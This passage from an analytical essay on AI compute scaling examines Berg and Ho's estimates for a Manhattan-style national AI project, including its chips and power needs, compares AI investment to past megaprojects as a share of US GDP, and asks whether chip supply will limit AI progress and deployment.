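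This figure comes from two calculations. Three years of spending at the Apollo rate, with 80% spent on hardware that improves by 30% a year, would buy enough chips for 1.2 × 10²⁹ operations in 100 days. Extending the trend in Nvidia's sales to American customers gives 27 million H100-equivalents, which could perform about 3 × 10²⁹ operations in the same time.

Berg and Ho calculated that these chips would need 7.4 GW, less than the 8.8 GW of gas-fired capacity that American companies already planned to install in 2027. The government could use the Defense Production Act, which lets it put its own orders first, much as Groves did with his priority rating. They therefore thought power would not be a bottleneck.

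Later evidence suggests that Berg and Ho's power estimate was much too low. Abilene needs 824 MW for about 1.02 million H100-equivalents, so 27 million would need about 22 GW at that ratio. Newer chips need less power per H100-equivalent, but even a Stargate site in Shackelford County, Texas, planned for 2028, would need about 2 GW for 4.2 million, which implies 13 GW for 27 million. Berg and Ho seem to have reduced their estimate because chips in training do arithmetic at only about 40% of their maximum rate, but a site still has to be able to supply the chips' full power demand. At 13 GW or more, the project would need more than all the new gas capacity planned for 2027, and building it quickly in one place would be far harder.

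They acknowledged other objections. A war over Taiwan, one of the likelier reasons to start such a project, could cut off the supply of chips. Huge orders would raise prices. Engineers also have to do a series of smaller runs to test a large one, and extra money wouldn't let them do these all at once. The date also depended on a prompt start, as the MAUD Committee's date for the bomb did, so it becomes harder to meet with each month that passes without a project.

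### AI investment as a share of the economy

Berg and Ho expected ordinary commercial growth to supply about as much money as their imagined project would, and so far they have been right. Juniewicz (2026) reports in *The AI boom has doubled computing infrastructure's share of US GDP* that AI-related spending on data centres, computers and networks was about 0.8% of US GDP in the first quarter of 2026. That equals the Apollo programme's peak share and is twice the Manhattan Project's peak share. At this rate, AI spending each year takes about the same share of GDP as the Manhattan Project's total cost would have taken if it had all been spent in one year.

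The estimate is approximate because national statistics do not separate AI from other computing. Epoch AI extended the 2015–2022 trend in computer purchases and attributed all purchases above it to AI. Spending on all computing infrastructure came to about 1.5%. Epoch AI's summary of the same work gives 1.4% for spending on AI data centres, hardware and networking, but that appears to be the figure for all computing.

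Apricitas, an economics newsletter, says the AI boom is "vastly exceeding the Manhattan or Apollo projects" as a share of the economy. On Juniewicz's figures, that is too strong for Apollo, but it may soon be true. *The AI Capex Boom Is Building Twice as Fast* (Slok, 2026) reports that analysts expect the largest cloud companies to invest about 3% of GDP each year from 2027 to 2029. This figure is not directly comparable with 0.8%, because those companies also build abroad and buy equipment for other purposes. Slok also notes that telecommunications investment peaked at 1.2% of GDP in 2000 and then collapsed.

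A government running a national project would therefore not need much more money. The project's main advantage would be that one organisation could use all the chips. Berg and Ho estimated that consolidation alone would give the largest project four to five times as much computing power and advance the trend by about a year.

### Whether physical supply will set the pace

Companies can do more with the chips they have. Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that the capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while the raw computing power behind it had grown only 2.6-fold. The leading laboratories can also take a larger share of the world's chips. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used 20–30% of AI computing power in 2025. If their use grew fourfold each year while the total grew 2.5-fold, their share would rise from a quarter to all of it in about three years. After that, their use could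 grow only as fast as the supply. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) concludes that continued scaling would by then require an economic transformation.

Better algorithms reduce the effect of a shortage on training too. If computing for training grows fourfold each year and algorithms halve the amount needed every eight months, effective computing grows about 11 times a year. If chip shortages cut the growth in computing to 2.5 times, effective computing still grows about seven times a year. An increase in effective computing that would have taken five years would then take a little over six.

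That calculation assumes that algorithms would improve just as fast with fewer chips, which is the main point in dispute. Physical supply matters less than it did if METR is right that AI assistance explains most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic. But if Tadepalli is right that extra computing for experiments explains about as much as AI assistance, a chip shortage would also slow algorithmic progress.

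Physical supply matters more for the spread of AI than for its first appearance. A company that discovers a better algorithm can train one very capable model on chips it already owns, but needs many more chips to run millions of copies. In May 2026 Epoch AI found that demand for the output of AI models was growing much faster than the capacity to produce it. So even if a forecast of when AI will first do a job is right, it may be years before there are enough chips for AI to do that job everywhere. Jets, similarly, first flew about five years before factories made them in large numbers.
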